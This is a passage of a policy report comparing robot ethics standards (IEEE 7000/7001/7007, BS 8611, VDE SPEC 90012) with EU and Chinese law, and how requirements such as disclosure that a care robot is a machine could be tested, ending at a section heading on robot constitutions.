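IEEE 7000, *Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, was published in 2021. Designers start by describing how and where people will use the system and whom it will affect. They then ask these people which values are at stake, considering likely benefits and harms, duties, and effects on people's character. They rank the values, turn the important ones into ethical requirements, and derive system requirements from those. They record the values and decisions so that others can trace a system requirement back to the value behind it.

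The home-care robot's designers might talk to users, relatives, carers and the operators who answer emergency calls. If these people rank honesty highly, the designers might require the robot always to answer truthfully when the user asks whether it is a person. This requirement is more specific than anything in BS 8611's general list, and an assessor could test it by asking the question in fifty ways.

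The same process could produce a different requirement. Suppose relatives of users with dementia argue that it would be cruel to correct someone who mistakes the robot for her late husband, and the group ranks comfort above honesty. The designers might then require the robot to change the subject. An assessor who checks only the process would find both sets of records equally complete.

The main objection to process standards is that they certify paperwork rather than behaviour. It applies to BS 8611 too, since careful designers could list deception as a hazard, rate the risk as low, and do nothing about it.

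Winfield, who helped to draft BS 8611, gives a partial reply in his paper with Winkle. They argue that an assessment can change the product. In their example, it led the designers to add a function that makes the bear "sleep" and to remove the child-minder function. They also point out that the risk of psychological harm may vary between cultures. Designers therefore need to involve users of different ages, genders and backgrounds rather than rely on their own judgement, and to repeat the assessment as the product develops. If a standard fixed the answers in advance, designers couldn't act on what these users tell them.

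The second argument is stronger. A function is easy to remove from an imaginary bear, but a real company may already have advertised and sold that function. Still, neither argument shows that an assessor should check only the records. Safety engineers also use process rules, especially against software faults, and they still measure how hard the arm hits. A certificate under IEEE 7000 would be much more informative if it listed the resulting requirements and marked the ones the finished robot had met in tests.

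*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes "machine transparency", which concerns what goes on inside a system, from "assurance transparency", which concerns the human decisions around it. The paperwork can provide the second kind. If a user comes to harm because she took the robot for a person, good records would show who had accepted that risk and why, though this would help a court more than it would help her.

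### Levels of transparency for different people

IEEE 7001 comes closer to a conventional test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system does, and meaningful to the person who receives it. The draft sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE has since ratified the standard, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes.

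An assessor checks whether the property that each level requires is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
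| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | The robot can explain why it has just done something | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can say what it would do in a situation the user describes | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
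| 5 | Not defined | The designers provide tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are independent, so a company can supply a simulation without a manual. Higher levels are not always better, because they can reveal private information, as any data recorder can, and because explanations made people overconfident in a system in research cited by Winfield and colleagues. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the level for each group through an ethical risk assessment such as the one in BS 8611. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, they decide against levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours, which it can indicate with lights and sounds.

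Level 4 would be valuable in a home-care robot. A user could ask "what would you do if I fell down?" and learn how long the robot would wait before overruling her refusal of help. But checking that the function is present doesn't establish that its answers are true, because a robot with a language model can give a fluent answer that bears little relation to how its other software would respond. Since the draft's definition requires honesty, an assessor would have good reason to ask the robot what it would do, then stage a fall and compare its response with its answer.

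The requirement about deception appears, unexpectedly, in level 1 for the general public and in none of the levels for users. It draws on a proposed "Turing Red Flag" law, under which people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. A care robot could therefore reach level 4 for its user without telling her that it is a machine, although a company that also wanted level 1 for the public would have to make the robot identify itself.

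Even this feature leaves room for interpretation. Winfield and colleagues give RoboTed level 1 for the public because it announces itself as a robot when it is switched on or wakes from sleep mode. If a care robot did the same and stayed awake for a month, a user with memory problems would hear the announcement only once in that time. The proposed law calls for an announcement at the start of every interaction, which the user might soon find unbearable.

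A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a robot with an accident recorder and nothing for its user could qualify. Winfield and colleagues write that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading. The correct statement gives the level for each group. For RoboTed, these are levels 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public, and 2 for each of the other three. They also call the draft a process standard, because it leaves the method of implementation to the designers. However, most of the levels for users, the public and accident investigators describe properties of the finished robot or its documentation, so for these groups the draft resembles a product standard.

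The objection about paperwork also applies to the levels for lawyers and expert witnesses. Judging by the two worked examples, a company reaches level 1 with a certificate for its quality management, level 2 with an ethical risk assessment, level 3 with processes for ethical governance, and level 4 with complete audit trails for all of these. A high level for this group is therefore strong evidence about the company's records but almost no evidence about the robot.

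Both worked examples are fictional, and the standard's drafters assessed them. They show how to fill in the form, but not whether two independent assessors would agree that an explanation is "meaningful" to a frightened 85-year-old.

### Grades from A to G

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, wanted a label that buyers could read at a glance. Project leader Sebastian Hallensleben says VDE modelled it on the energy-efficiency label on household appliances (VDE, 2022). *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the resulting specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which builds on a model from Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020).

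The model breaks each value into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables. For example, intelligibility is one criterion for transparency, and one of its indicators is whether the interface adequately informs users about the system's outcomes and mechanisms. The observables describe the possible findings for that indicator. The product gets an A if the designers based the interface on feedback from users and other affected people, a C if they designed it without involving them, and a G if they did not adapt the explanations to any particular group.

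For each indicator that applies, an assessor chooses the description that fits best. The grades convert to scores from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The average of the indicator scores, rounded to a whole number, gives the grade for the criterion, and the average of the criteria gives the grade for the value. The label shows five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.

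Averaging can hide a serious failure. Transparency has four criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of the system, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. Suppose a robot gets an A on three of them but a G on intelligibility, because nobody can interpret its decisions and its explanations suit none of its users. The average score is (0 + 0 + 6 + 0)/4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the robot gets a C for transparency. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define a "negative anchor" as an indicator that lowers its criterion to G if the product fails it completely, but their tables don't mark any indicator as one. A negative anchor would not change the C here, because it affects only the criterion's grade, and intelligibility already has a G.

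The rounding rule is also unclear. The score is to be "rounded to the next integer", and in the only worked calculation, 0.5 becomes 1. An average of 1.25 would become 1 under ordinary rounding but 2 if "next" means "next higher", so two assessors with identical findings could award different grades.

One indicator works in the opposite direction, giving the product an A for the protection of personal data if the developers can justify that a dataset contains none, whatever its grades on the criterion's other two indicators. This makes sense for a system that could leak only its training data, but a care robot trained entirely on simulated homes will soon hold a lot of personal data from a real one. The robot's grade therefore depends on whether the assessor counts what it records in use as part of the dataset.

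VDE SPEC 90012 specifies what to observe and how to score it, but deliberately sets no minimum score. A hospital could decide to buy only robots rated at least B for privacy, which would provide the limit required for a testable criterion.

### Whether indicators measure the value

Critics object that indicators tend to measure something easier to measure than the value itself. This objection applies to several of VDE's indicators. The grade for the interface depends on whether users gave feedback, not on whether they understand the robot. A product gets an A for informing users about the duration of security updates if the information comes in the box, even if the updates stop after a month. It also gets an A for risk assessment if its supplied documentation covers all the risks, however large they are. The proxies in SLEEC rules have the same weakness, since a user's assent is easier to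 detect than her autonomy.

The drafters concede part of this. Hauschke and Hildebrandt, quoting the earlier report, write that the lower levels of the model cannot be deduced from the higher ones, and that each level requires new normative decisions. On this view, an indicator is a negotiated stand-in for the value, and everyone can read it and argue about it, which is an advantage over a company's unexplained claim to respect privacy.

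It also makes the choice of negotiators important. The experts listed for VDE SPEC 90012 came from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, from universities, and from a few other organisations, including the testing company TÜV Süd. The list includes no patient or consumer organisations, and VDE's procedure doesn't require all potential stakeholders to take part. Someone who had cared for a parent with dementia might have proposed an indicator for whether users know they are talking to a machine.

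The specification has no such indicator. The closest indicators concern whether the interface and explanations inform people adequately and whether the developers examined the consent process for subtle manipulation. A robot that passed itself off as human could in principle get an A for transparency if its developers had tested the interface with users, provided good explanations, documented everything, and given outsiders access.

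In a presentation, Hallensleben gives another defence of graded descriptions, placing them between explicit ethical rules, such as one that puts a child's life above an old person's, and standards that cover only processes and structures, such as ethics boards. Buyers can learn something about the product from a label such as "Privacy A, Transparency D" and decide which value matters more to them. This is a sensible compromise for buyers who have a choice, but it does less for a care-home resident who lives with whatever robot the home has bought.

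The comparison with energy labels also has limits. A refrigerator's label is based on its electricity consumption, which anyone can measure with a meter. As Winfield and colleagues point out, transparency is not a single physical property. An average of scores for documentation, access and intelligibility has no natural unit, and a different but equally reasonable list of indicators could change a grade from B to D.

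VDE SPEC 90012 has since contributed to a joint specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, which the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced in November 2024. IEEE, VDE, the Positive AI initiative and the French research institute IRT SystemX produced the specification, which combines VDE's work with Positive AI's framework and IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd. Casadomo (2024), a Spanish trade publication, reports that it replaces a pass-or-fail verdict with ratings on six principles. They cover people's control over the system, how safe and robust it is, how it handles private and other data, how transparent it is, whether it treats different groups fairly, and how it affects society and the environment. Accountability, one of VDE's five values, is not among the six, although VDE places its indicators for human oversight under accountability.

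MISSION KI, a newer German quality standard for AI, also gives graded results. VDE (2025) expects public authorities to use it to compare products when buying them. Its test report shows the degree of compliance and where a system could improve. If many authorities set the same minimum grade in their tenders, that grade would start to work like a pass mark, even though the scale is voluntary.

### One requirement under four standards

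"Deception" can reasonably mean different things. RoboTed's designers worried that a child would think the bear had feelings, ARI's assessors worried that a user would think it was monitoring her, and the requirement for the home-care robot concerns whether its user thinks it is human. IEEE 7007, also published in 2021, addresses this ambiguity with ontologies, which are sets of concepts, definitions and logical axioms that people and software can share. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the standard's purpose as establishing what designers need for ethically driven methods. With an agreed ontology, a company, an assessor and a checking tool would all use the same definition of "deceive". An assessor could check that a specification uses its terms consistently, but that would not show whether the robot deceives anyone.

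| Standard | Result for the requirement that the robot must not deceive its user about being a machine | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | An entry for deception with a risk level, a measure and a way to verify it | The designers considered the hazard |
| IEEE 7000 | A requirement for this particular robot, if the people consulted rank honesty highly enough | The designers followed the process |
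| IEEE 7001, as drafted | A feature by which the robot identifies itself, at level 1 for the public | The feature is present or absent |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Grades for related matters, such as how the designers developed the interface | The product does better or worse than others on those matters |

A company could use several of these standards together. In Winfield and colleagues' vacuum cleaner example, the designers write a transparency specification, draft the product, assess its ethical risks under BS 8611, and repeat these steps until the specification is feasible and addresses those risks. After the same process, the care robot might identify itself every morning, answer truthfully when the user asks what it is, and use a different voice when a human operator is speaking.

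None of the four standards, however, requires an assessor to find out what the user believes. In a direct test, twenty people like the intended users could live with the robot for two weeks. On several days, including after calls from a human operator, an interviewer with no ties to the company would ask them who or what had just spoken to them. The robot would fail if more than an agreed number were mistaken. Twenty people is a small sample, so even if none of them were mistaken, the true share of users who would be could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Somebody would also have to set the limit for users with dementia, some of whom may mistake the robot for a person however often it corrects them.

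## Mandatory rules in the European Union and China

A company can sell a home-care robot without a transparency grade or an ethical hazard assessment, but it has to obey the law. The European Union (EU) regulates these robots through several laws, each covering some of the ethical, safety and security requirements. China also has several relevant laws, but in December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a single mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would include privacy and some security requirements.

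### One robot under four EU laws

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot like the ALMI prototype in the EU. At least four laws would apply.

| Law | Main demands | Applies from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Protection from moving parts, reliable controls, resistance to tampering that could cause a hazard | 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive | The manufacturer, plus an independent body for some safety functions that use machine learning |
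| AI Act (2024/1689) | No harmful manipulation, disclosure that the user is dealing with AI, further duties for high-risk systems | In stages from 2 February 2025 to 2 August 2028 | The manufacturer or an independent body, under national supervision |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Secure design, security updates, reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 for reports, 11 December 2027 for the rest | The manufacturer, or an independent body for some products |
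| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016/679) | A legal basis for using personal data, no more data than necessary, security, deletion | 25 May 2018 | Data-protection authorities, mostly after the robot is in use |

If the company presents the robot as a medical device, the EU's medical device rules apply as well.

The Machinery Regulation includes some requirements that seem more ethical than technical. Designers must address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Where relevant, a robot with some autonomy must tell people, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. An inspector can check whether the robot announces its movements, but the Regulation sets no limit for stress.

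For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses its own design, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the user's home, but lawyers could argue about whether it covers a network that stopped learning before the robot was sold. Software that notices a person's fall probably doesn't need this check, because the Regulation's safety functions protect people from the machine's hazards and the machine didn't cause the fall.

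Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. From December 2027, it must also normally supply security updates for at least five years. Some products, such as security cameras and smart-home assistants, face stricter assessment rules based on their core function. A care robot that fetches pasta also contains a camera and a voice assistant, so a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about its core function.

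### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act's most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Under the original Act, an AI system could be high-risk either as a safety component of a product that needed independent assessment or because the Act listed its use. The listed uses include inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices.

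These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some guides for manufacturers are out of date. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, for example, gives August 2027 for products.

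The amendment also changed how the Act applies to machinery. Under the compromise that the European Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The European Commission will instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislature has authorized it to adopt. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the two laws overlapped confusingly. The change partly addresses this, but manufacturers can't design for the new requirements until the Commission has written them.

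The care robot's software therefore comes under different rules depending on what it does. The detector that stops the arm before it hits someone falls under the Machinery Regulation. If the robot also infers distress from the user's face, as the dressing robot's exception for distress might require, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to that function from December 2027 because it is on the Act's own list.

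Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required the software that talks to the user to disclose that it is AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. Most people can see that a robot with a metal arm is a machine, so its maker might rely on this exception. A court might then have to decide whether the circumstances include the user's dementia.

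### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The Machinery Regulation requires protection from moving parts but doesn't set a force limit in newtons. Harmonised standards supply such details. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC (CEN's electrical counterpart) and ETSI, to write a standard. Their committees draft it and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

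Authorities must then presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. They can rebut this presumption of conformity with evidence, and it doesn't extend to other requirements. For example, a standard that limits how hard a robot's arm can hit someone creates no presumption that the robot avoids causing psychological stress.

Companies can prove compliance without harmonised standards, but this may be more expensive. For example, the maker of an emotion-recognition system may assess its own product under the AI Act if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist, perhaps because the standards committee is running late, a notified body must assess the product instead.

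Delays in standards have been common. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, but the standards committees missed their 2025 deadline. This was a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. In 2025 the Commission requested about forty standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. The European edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, gave a presumption of conformity under the old Machinery Directive, but the Commission has to cite standards again under the new Machinery Regulation.

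Robot Today writes that applying the AI Act to humanoids in practice depends on ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for industrial robots that balance. However, an ISO standard gives no presumption of conformity until a European body has adopted it and the Commission has cited it.

### Where the EU laws pull apart

Under the Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about their safety software's decisions. The manufacturer must be able to show these data to an authority for a year after the machine collects them. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and, in many cases, to delete data on request.

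The GDPR partly resolves this conflict. A company doesn't have to delete data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, so a user can't have the safety record erased early. But neither law specifies how detailed the record must be. The robot could store only that it detected a person 40 centimetres away and ordered a stop. This protects the user's privacy well, but without the image, an investigator couldn't tell whether the robot had mistaken a chair for a person.

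The laws also don't resolve the conflict between security updates and safety certification. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, but a fix that changes a certified safety function may first need a notified body's approval. Neither law specifies which version the robot should run in the meantime. The manufacturer could disable the network feature that attackers are using, as long as the robot doesn't need it to call for help.

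The EU laws contain some rules about how they fit together. The AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU product law covers. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. These rules settle many overlaps, but none sets a general order of priority between safety and privacy.

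If the user falls, images of her injuries can count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. One ground for using them without her consent is to protect her vital interests, but only if she is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The company may therefore rely on this ground if she is unconscious but not if she is alert and refuses, which is the same distinction that the repaired rule R3 makes. The law doesn't specify how a robot should decide whether a confused user is capable of consenting.

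If these rules don't settle a case, courts can turn to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above all four laws. The Charter allows only necessary and proportionate limits on rights such as privacy. Judges can use this test to weigh the interests in a case, but it doesn't give engineers a specific number in advance.

### China's standards system and ethical guidelines

China's preparations began with a plan for writing standards. In February 2026, a technical committee under the Industry Ministry presented a "Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System" to more than 120 researchers, executives and policymakers, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The system has six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. By the end of 2025, more than 140 companies in China were making humanoids,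 and Robot Today reports that their models had incompatible interfaces and unverified safety characteristics.

China's national standard system for humanoids is closer to a list of standards that committees have yet to write than to the complete national standard Robot Today calls it. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the ministry was still seeking comments on a guide that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028. Another Xinhua report, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意* (周, 2026), mentions standards for ethical constraints and for assessing the social effects of humanoids.

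The system also grades a robot's intelligence on five levels. Robot Today explains that the grade stays with the robot wherever it works, whereas ISO 10218 assesses each application separately. A grade could help a buyer compare robots, but it wouldn't show whether a robot is safe when holding a knife.

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. The artificial intelligence subcommittee of the national ethics committee for science and technology wrote them. Global Times lists five principles, covering human well-being, safety and human control, privacy, fairness, and accountability. Robots must carry a clear sign that they are robots, and people must be able to pause or stop them. Developers of companion robots must assess the risks of attachment and give users a way to end the relationship.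 They must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

Like a process standard, these guidelines mainly set out how developers should work. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, developers must repeat their risk assessment after a major update or a change in how people use the robot. A robot's degree of autonomy should also determine how closely people supervise it.

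The guidelines offer little help in ranking requirements. In an interview with the newspaper Science and Technology Daily (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*), Li Tao of Nankai University interprets the principle of putting people first to mean that human safety takes priority over technical efficiency. The principle does not settle the harder choice for a care robot, between a user's safety and her privacy, because both put people first.

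### A proposal to write a standard

Two days later, the Industry Ministry published a proposal about humanoids. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) called it "draft rules" and dated its release to 2 November, while Global Times described it as a proposal to develop a standard.

工业和信息化部's notice *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) supports the second description. In it, dated 2 December, the ministry invites comments on nine projects that are applying for approval. One attachment is marked "draft for comment", but it is a draft of the plan for the nine standards, not the text of any of them. Respondents likewise use the comment form to say whether the projects should go ahead. The ministry has therefore proposed to write an ethics standard and has described what it should contain.

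The plan allows 18 months for each standard, according to *Chiny chcą chronić ludzi przed emocjonalnym uzależnieniem od robotów* (2026), published by Wiedza o Chinach, a Polish site about China. If work began immediately, the text would be ready around June 2028, shortly before the EU's last high-risk duties begin to apply. Chinese officials expect companies to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. At that rate, companies would produce another 150,000 before the standard was finished.

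China's approach is less unified than a single standard would be, with separate projects among the nine for electrical safety, mechanical safety, sensitive personal data and data recording. Other laws also apply. *Chiny chcą zapobiec zakochiwaniu się w robotach. Szykują nowe przepisy*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita based on a BBC report, mentions rules from July 2026 that cover AI services imitating human communication and bar people under 18 from having virtual partners.

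China can also make voluntary standards binding. In November 2026, the Industry Ministry published draft rules that would require robots of every type to carry an identity code that follows a recommended national standard. As IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* explains, companies may ignore a recommended standard until a regulation refers to it, after which it is binding in practice within the regulation's scope. In the EU, by contrast, companies may ignore a harmonised standard even after the Commission has cited it, if they can prove compliance another way.

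### Which clauses a laboratory could test

Xinhua's Chinese report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists in detail what the proposed ethics standard would contain. Some clauses would be much easier to test than others.

| Proposed clause | Possible test | What the standard must still define |
|---|---|---|
| Unique, tamper-proof identifier | Try to change or copy it | How skilled an attacker it must resist |
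| One-touch switch for emotional mode | Press it and see whether the mode ends | Which behaviours belong to the mode |
| Encrypted biometric data | Read the robot's storage directly | Which encryption methods are acceptable |
| Irreversible erasure when the robot is scrapped | Try to recover data from a discarded robot | Whether copies on the company's servers count |
| User's confirmation before intimate contact | Stage contacts with and without confirmation | Which contacts are intimate and how long a confirmation lasts |
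| Automatic protection in private settings | Record what the robot stores and sends in a staged bathroom | Whether it may still detect a fall there |
| Limit on excessive emotional companionship | None yet | What to measure and how much is excessive |
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | None yet | What dependence is and what counts as encouraging it |

The identifier and the switch are the easiest to check. Chinese companies had assigned identity codes to more than 28,000 humanoids by May 2026, according to IT之家, although having a code doesn't show that the code is tamper-proof. An assessor can confirm that one touch of the switch turns off the emotional mode. But a robot controlled by a language model may have no separate emotional mode, so it could keep telling the user it missed her after she presses the switch.

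The clause on disclosing that a robot is a robot can lead to several tests, because news reports describe it differently. In Xinhua's wording, a robot must keep indicating that it is a robot while it is switched on. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), a report from Paraguay, describes a disclosure when the robot is switched on, and Rzeczpospolita describes regular reminders. A permanent light on the robot's chest might satisfy the first version, and a single spoken sentence might satisfy the second. The drafters will have to choose a version, and they should consider whether a user with dementia would notice or understand the light.

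The ban on encouraging dependence needs both a definition and a measure. One approach is for an assessor to inspect the robot's training rewards and the product team's targets, since the Science Ministry's guidelines already rule out optimising for attachment or longer use. However, a robot trained only to earn high satisfaction ratings might still learn to make users attached to it.

An assessor could also test the robot's conduct by staging 300 conversations in which a user says goodbye, and failing the robot if it ever pleads with her to stay. If it passed all 300, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that it pleads in fewer than 1% of such conversations. This would be a good test for one form of pressure, but a robot that passed could still discourage the user from visiting friends.

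A third approach is to measure the effect on users. Researchers could randomly assign people to robots with the emotional mode on or off, then compare how much time the two groups spend with other people after six months. Random assignment matters because lonely people might otherwise choose the more affectionate robot, making it look as if the robot had caused their loneliness. Someone would still have to decide how large an effect is unacceptable.

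EU law has a similar gap. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability, when these distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a robot that leads a lonely user to spend all her savings on robot subscriptions, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that leads her to stop calling her sister.

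China's proposed clauses also bring back the conflicts over bathroom cameras and data recorders. Drafters could settle the camera conflict within the ethics standard by stating which sensors may stay on in the bathroom. The conflict over data recorders would be harder to settle because data recording has its own project.

### Who may decide questions of rights

A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how to measure an impact, but critics argue that it has no authority to decide how much privacy people must give up for safety, or how much companionship is too much for a lonely person. These decisions affect the rights of people to whom the committee's members aren't answerable. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this case against the AI Act in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in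 standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights.

Defenders of the EU system reply that its standards are voluntary and that elected legislators have already set the essential requirements. The first argument is fairly weak, since a company that ignores a standard may need a notified body or have to build its own case for compliance. The second works well for a requirement such as protection from moving parts, where engineers can draw on injury data. It works less well when the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level, because most of the decision lies in judging what is acceptable.

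Public institutions also supervise the committees. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object to one. In James Elliott (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. In 2024, the Court ruled in favour of an organisation that wanted access to harmonised toy safety standards free of charge. These safeguards are valuable, but they mostly operate after a committee has made its choices.

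Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in European standardisation before the vote on the final text, through organisations that the EU funds to represent them. These organisations don't vote on the final text. They also have few staff to follow many technical committees, while a large manufacturer can send an employee to each meeting that affects its products.

The question of legal authority is simpler in China. Under the country's Standardization Law, the State Council, China's central government, approves mandatory national standards or authorises their approval, so a manufacturer can't dismiss them as the opinion of a private committee. Companies may not sell products that violate these standards, and anyone can read them free of charge.

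But state approval doesn't ensure that the people affected have a say. The comment period for the nine projects lasted only seven days (3 to 9 December), although the drafts themselves should go through a separate consultation. In 2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) planned to staff its humanoid standards committee with industrial and technical experts from companies, research institutes and universities. The plan doesn't mention patients, carers or consumer groups.

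The drafters of the ethics standard include Peking University and the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, according to Wiedza o Chinach. UBTECH has presented a humanoid with silicone skin that can mirror more than 20 emotional states, Rzeczpospolita reports. The company would therefore be helping to define "excessive emotional companionship" while selling a product that the definition could restrict. Its engineers know what an emotional mode does and whether a proposed test would work, which is a good reason to include UBTECH, but it should provide evidence rather than choose the limit.

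Both systems could divide the work of writing a testable criterion. Engineers could design the test procedure and report how reliable it is, and a legislature, or a public body that has heard from users and carers, could set the limit and publish its reasons. This division is easier for deciding how many minutes a robot should wait after a user refuses an ambulance than for emotional dependence, where choosing what to measure is itself an ethical decision. For example, if a committee measures dependence by hours of use, a bedridden person who talks to her robot all day will count as highly dependent, even if she would talk to a visitor instead whenever one came.

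## Testing robots that run on learned models

Once a public body has set a limit, a laboratory has to test whether a robot meets it. The force test for an industrial arm works because the arm repeats a programmed movement, so engineers can list the likely contacts and measure each one. In many newer robots, a trained neural network replaces the fixed program and produces movements from camera images and an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen". *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one such design from Google DeepMind. One model plans the task and talks with people, and another, a vision-language-action model, converts images and words into motor commands.

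### Why a clear requirement can be untestable

Chen and colleagues point out that conventional hazard analysis starts from a finite list of the machine's functions. A robot that accepts any instruction has no such list for the assessor to work through. For example, the requirement "Never put anything flammable on a hot stove" is clear and easy to test with one soft toy and one stove. But the user may ask the robot to dry the toy, to put it somewhere warm, or to clear the table, and any of these instructions might lead the robot to put the toy on the stove.

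The harm also depends on what the objects are. Setting a toy on a hot stove can take the same movement and force as setting a saucepan there, so a force sensor would record nothing unusual. An action that is usually cautious can also be dangerous in some surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. Testing the pull-over manoeuvre on its own would probably not have revealed the problem.

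Learned behaviour can also change with details that should not matter. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanoid Factors* that many methods for handling objects often fail when the camera's viewpoint differs from the training data. For example, a humanoid that puts a pan down safely while looking straight at it may drop the pan when its head is turned.

Updating a robot's model can replace, within a day, behaviour that a laboratory spent months testing. Liu and colleagues expect humanoids to need continual retraining to acquire human-like skills. According to Parada, one of Google DeepMind's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

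### Generating the missing list of hazards

ARGOS, the software behind the example of the robot carrying hot soup, tries to make up for the missing list of functions. It extracts the risk factors from a short scenario and looks up their physical attributes in a table that experts prepared. For example, a child moves unpredictably, and a delivery needs stability. A language model then combines up to three factors and describes how they could cause harm. Finally, it writes a safety requirement, using a list of the robot's capabilities and relevant passages from standards such as ISO 13482. Chen and colleagues used ARGOS to derive 365 hazards from 48 scenarios.

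Most of the improvement seems to come from the table of attributes. In a scenario with a rose and a balloon, a model without the table limited the robot's speed to 0.1 metres per second, although a thorn can burst a balloon at any speed. With the table, the model limited the force instead. When only the text of standards was added, the requirements scored 7.28 out of 10, compared with 7.38 when nothing was added. That difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that quoting a standard is enough.

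A second language model gave these scores. To check them, three people scored 108 of the hazard descriptions without knowing which method produced each one. They scored ARGOS highest on all three criteria. For finding rare hazards, for example, they gave it 7.26 and a plain prompt 6.43. However, the model's scores were about 1.5 points higher than theirs. It also scored a step-by-step prompt slightly above the plain one for rare hazards, while the people scored the plain one clearly higher. One step-by-step answer repeated the risk of slipping six times.

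The model scored the finished requirements from ARGOS 7.97 and those from the plain prompt 7.38, but this is weak evidence because only the model judged them. The evaluation also didn't include a robot. Chen and colleagues call the requirements testable, but the one for hot soup gives the deceleration limit as a symbol, "A_safe", instead of a number. They deliberately leave such details to engineers because language models tend to make them up. To test the requirement, an assessor would still need a value for the limit, a procedure and a rule for deciding whether the robot passes.

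### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

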